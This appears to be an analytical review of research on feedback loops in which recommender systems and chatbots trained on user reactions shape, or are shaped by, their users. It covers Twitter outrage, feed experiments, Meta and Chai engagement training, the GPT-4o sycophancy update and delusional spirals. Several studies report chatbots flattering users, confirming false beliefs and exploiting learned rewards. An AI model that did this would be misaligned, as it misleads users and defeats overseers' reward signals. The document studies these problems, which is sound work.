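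If a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual likes and shares one day, Brady and colleagues' model predicted 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The model adjusted for how much the user tweeted, their number of followers, the outrage they had expressed in the past week, and the feedback on their other tweets. Compounding the 2–3% day after day would be wrong, because the feedback would have to keep doubling. However, the effect was smaller in people who had been tweeting for longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users had already done much of their learning. If so, the average understates how much likes had shaped them.

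Brady and colleagues acknowledge that tweet histories cannot establish the cause, so they ran two experiments, with 120 people each, on a simulated version of Twitter. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. When outraged tweets earned more likes, people chose them increasingly often. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. People can therefore learn restraint as well as outrage from likes, depending on what the audience and the ranking favour.

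The incentive limits what the experiments show about conditioning because it gave participants a reason to work out the rule. Verplanck's subjects had a similar reason, since he told them to work for points. Many social media users also want likes, but few have been told to earn as many as they can.

People also learned from what others posted. Before making any choices, some participants scrolled through a feed in which three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage. They were more likely to pick a tweet expressing outrage on their first turn, before they had received any likes, and likes affected their later choices less. On Twitter itself, users in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage and responded less to likes. They could have been copying the people around them, or angry people may choose to connect with other angry people. Brady and colleagues think both probably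 happen.

This evidence concerns what people express. Someone may write angrier tweets because they get more likes, without feeling angrier or finding other people's angry tweets more worth reading. But those tweets still give the ranking system more outrage to rank and more data on how audiences respond to it. Likes can therefore change a ranking system's training data even if nobody's private judgement has changed.

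### Why activity logs cannot identify a changed user

Even when a platform records every click, a rise in a user's overall click rate doesn't show that the user has changed. The gardener's rate can rise simply because his feed now holds more of the angry posts he always tended to click on. The teachers' comments that Craigie and Garcia counted pose the same problem.

The platform can allow for this by looking at angry posts separately. But suppose his click rate on those rises from 30% in January to 46% in June. He may have come to like angry posts more. Or the system may have learned that he responds to angry posts about gardens and local councils, and stopped showing him angry posts about football. If he would always have clicked on 46% of the posts it now selects, then the system has become better at choosing posts for him and his tastes haven't changed. The platform can't tell which explanation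 is right from its log, because the log doesn't record how he would have responded in January to the posts he saw in June.

Researchers cannot tell from logs how many clicks the recommendations caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of people who visit Amazon for winter gloves and click on a recommended hat. Some of them would have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates counted such clicks when they attributed roughly 10–30% of site activity and revenue to recommendations, so they probably overstated the effect.

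An experiment during the 2020 US election shows how a click rate can mislead. Researchers reduced how much content from politically like-minded sources appeared in some Facebook users' feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that these users spent about as much time on Facebook as before and engaged less with like-minded content in total, but were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. In a log, this would look like a growing taste for such posts, but it could equally have happened because the posts were scarcer or the remaining ones were more interesting.

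Random assignment solves part of the problem, because if researchers give two randomly chosen groups different feeds, the feeds must have caused any reliable difference that develops. To compare the groups, researchers still need both to judge the same things, and most experiments so far have used survey questions. Researchers can detect a change in political opinion this way, but not whether people would now approve of a post they would once have ignored.

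### Turning a ranking algorithm off and on

In the largest early experiments, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 election to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and led them to use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

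*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reached a similar conclusion from experiments with YouTube videos. People watched a first video, then chose each following one from four recommendations, for up to five videos. One version of the recommender offered mostly videos with the same political slant as the last one, while another offered an equal mix. People's choices affected what they saw next, as on the real site, but a single session could not show what happens over months.

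These null results count against the idea that a ranking algorithm can quickly remake its users' politics. They don't show whether the algorithm had already influenced those users before the experiment began. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years might keep the opinions they formed and the accounts they followed even after the ranking is removed.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this by turning the algorithm on for some users as well as off for others. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. Each group therefore included some people who had to switch feeds and others who kept the one they had.

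| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Stayed on algorithmic feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Found criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
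| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching to the algorithmic feed made people use X more and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. Switching away from it had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. X's algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists than the chronological feed did, and people who switched to it began to follow some of those activists. Follows remain in place when a user leaves the algorithmic feed. After the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

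The loop's effects can therefore remain in a platform's data after the algorithm that caused them is replaced. If X had gone back to an older ranking system at the end of the summer, that system would still have learned from the new follows. But a new follow doesn't necessarily mean that a user's tastes have changed, because he may have discovered an account he would have enjoyed at any time. The shift in opinions is better evidence of change, but persuasion would explain it more simply than conditioning, since the experiment did not reward anyone for holding a particular view.

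Another reason for caution is that the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older and better educated than the other participants, and may also have differed from them in ways the researchers could not measure. Adjusting for the measured differences did not remove the asymmetry. The effects also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

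Even turning the algorithm on had no effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarization (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other). This agrees with the results from Facebook and Instagram. But Gauthier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a browser extension influenced affective polarization by moving hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds. The effect on polarization probably depends more on what a ranking algorithm promotes than on whether a feed has one.

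### YouTube's recommendations and its real viewers

An algorithm can also steer users away from what they would choose. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared real viewers with bots that watched whatever YouTube recommended. They used the viewing histories of a large panel of Americans and deliberately included many of the few who watched a lot of far-right videos.

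For each history, four automated accounts watched the 60 videos that the real person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random video from the sidebar, and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist news and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The recommendations seem to have moderated what these people would have watched.

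The method also helped test whether YouTube overreacts when people watch several highly partisan videos in a row. Logs show that these people tend to watch more such videos afterwards, but not whether recommendations are the cause. Accounts that had watched the same run and then followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than those the real people went on to choose. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that such a run is a sign that the person's own interests have shifted.

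A second experiment measured how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. Accounts with a history of far-right viewing switched to watching what a moderate viewer watched. After 30 to 40 of these videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the accounts had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. A few remained on the homepage even after 90 videos. A viewer who changed habits would therefore soon see different suggestions, at least in the sidebar.

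These experiments provide more evidence about the recommender than about the person. A bot's taste cannot change, whatever it watches. The researchers define a person's preference as the difference between what the person watched and what the recommender would have served. If years of recommendations had given that person a taste for far-right videos, this method would count the taste as the person's own. YouTube also changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, and the bots ran in early 2023, so the results provide little evidence about the period that first caused alarm. They are strong evidence that recommendations were not pulling viewers further to the extreme in early 2023, but they cannot show where the viewers' preferences came from.

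### Engagement with posts that people do not want

Ranking by engagement may exploit weaknesses people already have, even if it rarely changes their politics. Milli and colleagues looked for this in February 2023 by asking 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

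| Algorithm's selection compared with the newest tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political topics only | −0.18 |

Overall, people wanted the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than those they would have seen without it, but they wanted its political choices less. Twitter's tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So it had learned to select political posts that held people's attention but that they said they wanted less. This is close to pure exploited bias, because it requires only a gap between what people respond to and what they say they want. *Value misalignment in X's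 feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the feeds of 715 X users, likewise treats engagement as at best an indirect guide to the values people state.

Survey answers can also mislead. People may say they want less anger because it sounds better, and someone who replies to an angry post may value the argument. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the 20 or so tweets by what each user said they wanted. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want would therefore remove some of what ranking by engagement exploits, but leave a preference for their own side that people seem to hold on reflection.

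The survey took place at a single point in time, so it could not show whether readers' feelings about their opponents stayed worse. It also compared the algorithm's selections with the newest tweets from accounts people followed, and the algorithm had probably already influenced some of those follows, as it did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. If so, the baseline was not completely independent of the algorithm, and the comparison may understate the algorithm's total effect.

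### Predictive policing, a loop in which nobody's judgement changes

A system can also distort its own training data without influencing anyone. Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will happen from records of past crime. Officers patrol where the software predicts crime and record the crime they find there, but find none in places they don't patrol. Earlier patrols therefore produce the records that direct later ones.

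Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and sends the only officer to the area it stands for. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

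If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols drifts to a level that depends on the starting records and on chance, rather than to the even split that would reflect the equal rates. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, nearly all patrols eventually go to B, but this could take a very long time. By a rough calculation, if each area starts with 100 records, B would need about 200,000 before it had twice as many as A. The gap opens faster when the rates differ more, or when old records expire so that new ones count for more.

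Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. The busier district had 56.7% of the estimated crime and should have received the same share of patrols. When the urn model used only crimes that officers discovered, it ended up sending all patrols there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it, even under the generous assumption that reports matched the true crime rates.

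The researchers' remedy is to discard some records from the area with more patrols. Let $p$ be the share of patrols that go to A, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area. New records arrive at rates $p\lambda_A$ and $(1-p)\lambda_B$. If the police keep each record from A with probability $1-p$ and each record from B with probability $p$, the rates become

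$$p(1-p)\lambda_A \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(1-p)\lambda_B$$

These are proportional to the crime rates, so the patrols no longer bias the records. In the simulations, this correction brought the urn close to the right allocation.

A feed can go wrong in the same way. If it shows a man nine angry posts for every one about gardening, and he likes both equally, he will click on about nine times as many angry posts. Counting clicks per showing corrects for this, much as discarding records does for patrols. But in Ensign and colleagues' model, police visits never change the crime rate. If seeing angry posts makes the man more likely to click on the next one, his clicks per showing will rise too, and the correction won't distinguish his new taste from one he always had.

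## Evidence from chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions from its users, then tested the new version on users of the same product. Such a test can track the feedback loop more closely than click logs can, because the researchers know which reactions were used in training and can compare randomly chosen groups of users. Companies seldom publish these experiments, so much of the other evidence comes from OpenAI's account of an update that went wrong and from records of people's conversations.

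### Why Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye

Han and colleagues trained three versions of one Llama model, varying only how much weight training gave to the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the best score. The researchers then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

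| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The change was small in absolute terms. Out of a million replies, about 1,000 received a heart without the extra training, and about 1,280 did with the most extra training. The researchers calculated that the 9.7% rise could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because their calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

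The goodbyes came from users' habit of leaving a heart as they end a conversation, often on a farewell. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The classifier used only the text, so it could not distinguish a farewell that pleased the user from one that came as an already pleased user was leaving. Training then produced farewells at other times too. One reply to a user's greeting said how nice it had been to chat, and the version with the most weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which tend to keep a conversation going.

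However, goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts. Their share of replies grew by only about two percentage points between the first and last versions. If the extra goodbyes had also earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by about 2%, but it rose by 28%. A warmer tone is a more likely cause. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts also rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The classifier was poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones, so training on it could improve the chatbot's manner but not its accuracy.

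The experiment shows that users like some replies for reasons other than quality, and that a model trained on users' reactions can pick up this preference. Both findings could hold even if the users never changed. Han and colleagues compared the average rate of hearts between groups, but did not check whether people who had used the warmer chatbot for longer left hearts more readily on the same kind of reply. Another of their results suggests that users' tastes were fairly stable. They scored ten earlier models with the same classifier, and the scores correlated closely (0.95) with how the rate of hearts had changed in live tests of those models. The correlation would probably have been weaker if users' tastes had shifted much between those tests.

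There is no sign of conditioning either. Users were not rewarded for giving a heart, because the model stayed the same throughout the test. If the farewells rewarded any behavior, it was ending the conversation.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that a chatbot can reward people for using it. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to characters such as friends, mentors and fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to choose what these characters say. Without changing the chatbot's weights, the company had it write four candidate replies to each message and showed the user only the one that a small reward model scored highest.

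The reward model learned from what users had done after earlier replies. One version counted a reply as good if the user went on talking, and another if the user had not pressed the button for a different reply. The researchers assigned new users to these versions, to a combination of the two, or to the chatbot without a reward model, and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
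|---|---|---|
| The user will go on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The company reports conversations up to 70% longer across all its experiments. In this comparison, the version that produced the longest conversations had the smallest gain in returning users, so a company that measured only conversation length would have picked that version.

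Because the researchers assigned people at random, the better replies must have caused most of the extra visits. Users got those replies only by opening the app, so the replies fit the definition of a reinforcer for using it. This is about as clear as evidence for the second link gets in a deployed chatbot, although better coffee reinforces visits to a café in the same sense. The result concerns use and doesn't show whether people came to judge replies differently.

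The gain in returning users also grew over the month, which could reflect a strengthening habit but could equally come from a constant difference in daily retention. If two groups of equal size keep 95% and 94% of their users each day, the first will have about 1% more users after one day and about 37% more after 30 days, even though nobody has become more attached. To show a strengthening habit, the researchers would have had to show that the daily difference itself grew.

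Irvine and colleagues also planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. The replies that kept people talking in one round would then influence what users saw in the next.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta has since run a cycle much like this one. From January 2024, it developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters that users can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team repeatedly collected new conversations, trained new reward models on them, updated the chatbot and tested it on users for a week. Of the eight versions tested after the public launch in July 2024, seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in the share of days on which people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users interacted with them.

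The researchers found that predicted user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions.
- They tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common.
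- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, had a different balance of positive and negative reactions from others, so a reward model could do well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.
- A reward model could also learn to respond to how happy the user had seemed earlier, whatever the latest reply was like.

Meta's main reward therefore came from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only helped to select examples for an earlier stage of training, so users' reactions still influenced the model, but less strongly. Because the annotators favored engaging replies, their choices could also teach the model to put charm ahead of accuracy.

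Optimizing heavily for a learned reward also failed by Meta's own measure. In tests on user conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's about 71% of the time, an unusually high win rate. Yet people used the characters no more often than before, and active users engaged with them 2.9% less. The team afterwards tried to keep the win rate below 65%. This limits how far a company can go by exploiting a fixed reward model, since real users stop responding as the model predicts.

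Nie and colleagues also published figures that bear on whether raters' standards changed, although they did not collect them for that purpose. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in about 61% of September's live chats, but only 50–51% of the time in three later batches, no better than chance. The drop more likely came from a change in the conversations and replies, which no longer resembled the model's training data, than from a change in the annotators' preferences. A reward model trained on everything up to December was right about 64% of the time on the September batch and 67% on the December one. If the annotators had come to prefer what they used to reject, a single model would have had trouble fitting both batches, unless the text revealed when a chat took place.

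Meta deliberately kept the annotators' guidelines almost the same. Users have no such guidelines, so their standards could drift more easily. Nie and colleagues report no comparable test of users.

A style can also spread through this kind of training without anyone rewarding it. The researchers removed all emojis before the reward model scored the replies, so using them could no longer earn a higher score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the model was continuing real conversations that already contained emojis and copied them. Similarly, if an assistant praises every draft from the woman who writes short stories, her conversations could teach the next version to do the same, even if she never rates a reply.

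### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

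Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they had not been looking specifically for sycophancy, and none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because the users had liked it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT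 change over time.

That explanation fits the fact that users liked the model in a test, yet the company had to withdraw it days after release. People can prefer a warm reply in a single comparison but find the same warmth irritating by the tenth time. If many users reacted this way, exposure made them less fond of flattery, whereas a runaway loop would require them to grow fonder of it. But the people who complained may not have been typical. Others may have noticed nothing or enjoyed the flattery, and OpenAI did not publish figures showing how ratings changed between Friday and Monday.

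It is also uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the problem. To measure this, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without that signal, and it reports no such test in either statement.

The episode could have reinforced the behaviour of the model, its users and the company. Training reinforced replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. The users' own behaviour is unlikely to have been reinforced, because everybody got the flattering model, however they had rated replies. The model may have rewarded people for opening ChatGPT, but it was fully available for only a few days.

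OpenAI fits the pattern much better, because its results come quickly and depend on its own releases. It changed its training and saw favourable test results, which gave it a reason to release. After the release brought complaints, it promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. In conditioning terms, approval encouraged the decision to release and criticism discouraged repeating it. A single episode cannot establish that conditioning occurred, since the staff could have drawn the same lesson by thinking about what had happened.

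The testers are also overseers in the sense used here, and at least some of them still disliked the model's behaviour. Their standards had not changed, but the company gave their judgement less weight than the ratings.

### False beliefs in long conversations

Changes in raters would be easier to see in people who talk to a chatbot for months. Some such people have reportedly come to believe that they had made a great discovery or awakened a conscious machine. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from 19 people with such experiences, most of whom came to the study through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

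A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning something impossible or wildly implausible that the writer seemed to mean seriously. About 15% of the people's messages did so, and 29% of the chatbots'. The researchers then estimated how far each such message raised the odds of another one later. In simplified form, the influence on a message is

$$\text{influence} = \beta \sum_{j} e^{-\lambda k_j}$$

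where the sum covers earlier delusional messages, $k_j$ is how many turns ago message $j$ came, $\beta$ is the strength of the influence and $\lambda$ is how fast it fades. If such messages follow one another closely, their influences add up before they fade. The researchers estimated this separately for four paths.

| Path of influence | Turns until half the influence is gone | Average increase in log-odds |
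|---|---|---|
| From chatbot to person | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| From person to chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| From a person's messages to their own later ones | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| From a chatbot's messages to its own later ones | 2.52 | 1.09 |

An increase of 0.38 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5, and an increase of 1.09 multiplies them by about three. People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had by far the largest accumulated influence. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it.

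A statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the person fitted the logs significantly worse. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the person and the chatbot amplify each other's false beliefs. With so many messages, however, even a weak influence would be statistically significant. The method also shows only that one kind of message helps to predict another. A sleepless week or a frightening event could have made a person's messages more delusional for several days, and the chatbot's agreement might then have predicted the next message without causing it. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that trying to induce delusions in an experiment to settle the question would be unethical.

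The labels were also imperfect. When the language model marked a person's message as delusional, a majority of three human raters disagreed about a third of the time. The sample also contains only people who came to harm, so it cannot show how often chatbots have this effect or how often they talk somebody out of a false belief.

"Reinforcing" a belief here means strengthening it, which need not involve operant conditioning. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages to the same 19 people. Sycophancy that constant could hardly have rewarded one statement over another, but it could have rewarded people for continuing to write. They also found that conversations went on for much longer after messages expressing friendship or romantic interest, as would be expected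 if such messages rewarded people for continuing. But people already attached to the chatbot would also have been more likely both to exchange such messages and to stay.

The logs could provide a better test. If conditioning occurred, the chatbot's agreement directly after a user's delusional statement should have had more effect than the same idea raised by the chatbot after an ordinary statement. Mehta and colleagues' model combines the two cases.

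Batista and Griffiths showed with their number puzzle that a false belief can grow without any reward. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to extend this kind of argument to whole conversations. Its simulated users reason perfectly from what they hear, yet a sycophantic chatbot can still make them confident in something false. Stopping the chatbot from making things up does not solve the problem, presumably because it can still mislead by choosing which true things to mention. Such a spiral can therefore develop in users who are neither gullible nor fond of praise, though real people may be both.

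### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

The 19 people's logs contain no ratings, so they cannot show whether the changed beliefs would have affected training. Anthropic has ratings for a much larger set of conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not express their values. They call this potential for disempowerment. A chatbot that confirms a user's theory about a government plot could distort the user's beliefs. One that calls a user's partner a narcissist may replace the user's own judgement, and one that writes every message to that partner may replace the user's own actions.

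Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk was the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, found in about 76 of every 100,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Where beliefs were at risk, the user usually asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. In most of these conversations, the problem grew worse over time. Milder versions of the exchanges in the 19 people's logs therefore occur in ordinary use, but rarely.

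To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Could distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher for all three |
| User appears to have adopted false beliefs | Higher |
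| User appears to have made value judgements that were not their own | Much lower |
| User appears to have taken actions that were not their own | Much lower |

The low ratings in the last two rows are less informative than they look. The researchers often recognised these cases because the user expressed regret, for example about having sent a message that Claude wrote, and someone who regrets following advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. By contrast, a person who holds a false belief usually doesn't know that it is false. Most users whom Claude had apparently misled kept their false beliefs and rated the conversation well.

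Of the evidence from chatbots in use, this comes closest to showing the third and fourth links together. Exposure seems to have changed what some people believed, and they then gave the kind of feedback that can enter training. But it is a guess that the changed beliefs affected the ratings. These people may have liked Claude's agreement from the start, and there are no earlier ratings of the same replies to compare with the later ones.

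The higher ratings do not show that users preferred the risky replies either. A rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. People who want support in a crisis may be more grateful for any attentive reply than people who want a bug fixed. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern held within different subjects, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. People also chose whether to leave a rating, and those who came to regret a conversation weeks later may never have changed theirs.

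Another difficulty is that some of the conversations may have been good ones. In an invented example from the paper, a user with a deadline has eaten nothing by 1 p.m. and asks the assistant to decide what to do. One reply tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers' grader counted the first reply as supporting disempowerment, although many people would welcome it. High ratings for such directness don't necessarily show a weakness in the raters. It is much harder to defend a chatbot that confirms a user's belief that intelligence agencies are stalking them.

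The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. A loop in which training increased the behaviour and users came to want more of it could produce this rise, but so could other changes. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. Better models could also have raised the share by making fewer ordinary mistakes. For example, if 20 of 1,000 ratings in a month concern risky conversations and 600 concern plain errors, halving the errors raises the risky share from 2% to nearly 3% with no additional risky conversations. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over months instead of jumping on release, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause.

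Finally, they tested whether a reward model passes on the users' apparent preference. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies and drew up to 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best one. As the number of replies to pick from grew, the share of disempowering replies among its picks would have risen if the model favoured them and fallen if it penalised them. The share barely changed.

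So the users' thumbs favoured these conversations, while the preference model was roughly neutral about such replies. The outcome may depend heavily on what a reward model includes besides raw approval, as OpenAI found when it added thumbs to its own. The test does not show what a preference model trained only on Claude users' thumbs would have chosen. It also used invented conversations and a grader that sometimes classified similar replies differently, which could have hidden a modest preference. Even true neutrality would be weak protection, because if a model already gives such replies for other reasons, a neutral reward model will leave them in place.

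## Tests of ways to weaken the loop

Researchers have tested several changes to training that could each break one of the four links. Most of the tests used simulated raters or small artificial tasks, and none measured whether real raters' standards had changed. Other remedies, such as rotating raters, are still proposals.

### Ratings given after the consequences are known

People can be pleased with advice that turns out badly. A developer could weaken the link between pleasing words and high ratings by asking for ratings only after people have seen the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps.

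1. A simulated customer who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution asks the assistant about three models and decides whether to buy one.
2. Another language model simulates what happens next. For example, the customer finds out whether the television really has 8K.
3. Knowing this, the simulated customer compares the service with that of another assistant and picks the better one.
4. The researchers train the assistant on these choices.

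Ordinary training skips the second step, so an assistant can earn a good rating by raising false hopes. Rating in hindsight removes that reward, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed.

The researchers scored each purchase by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable item scored −1. Buying a suitable item scored the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. The assistant's average score was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings and +0.18 after training with hindsight. When the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes, the score was still +0.12.

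Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained in each way.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which assistant misled people. The participants shopped for products to meet invented requirements and read replies written in advance, but the difference in regret was large.

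A company that uses the method may receive less approval. In the simulation, satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1 was 0.41 with hindsight training and 0.97 without it. The method also requires consequences that someone can simulate. It is easy to check whether a television has 8K, but hard to simulate how a year of praise will affect the woman who writes short stories.

Liang and colleagues calculate how much can be missed by looking only a limited number of steps ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the total rewards of two assistants can differ by at most 10. Looking ten steps ahead can miss up to 3.1 of that difference, and looking fifty steps ahead up to 0.05. A short simulation would leave out effects such as slow changes in a rater.

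Hindsight also does little about rater change, because a rater whose taste has changed, like the converted Bob, will judge the consequences by the new taste.

### Written rules, checkable answers and AI judges

Developers can also reward something other than how much a reply pleases people. Wen and colleagues' models misled people far less when rewarded for correct answers, but many requests have no answer that a program can check.

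For such requests, a developer can write down what makes a good reply. Ye and Benton had a strong model stand in for a human expert and write grading rules for a weaker model that graded short stories. Qwen3-8B then achieved up to 35% of the improvement that direct training on the expert's ratings could produce, using about a fiftieth as many of those ratings. Nearly all the gain came from the first set of rules rather than later revisions. For Claude Haiku 4.5's research plans, written rules worked no better than the original grading instructions.

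Another option is the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derive, but it does not remove any sycophancy the model had before this stage of training.

An AI judge with fixed weights and no memory cannot grow used to praise over several months, as a human rater might, but it can still have biases learned from the human ratings it was trained on. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives the example of Tulu 3, a family of open models trained partly on preference ratings from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had learned a bias from its raters, it could have passed that bias on to models those raters never saw. The paper proposes a way to look for such a bias but has not yet measured one.

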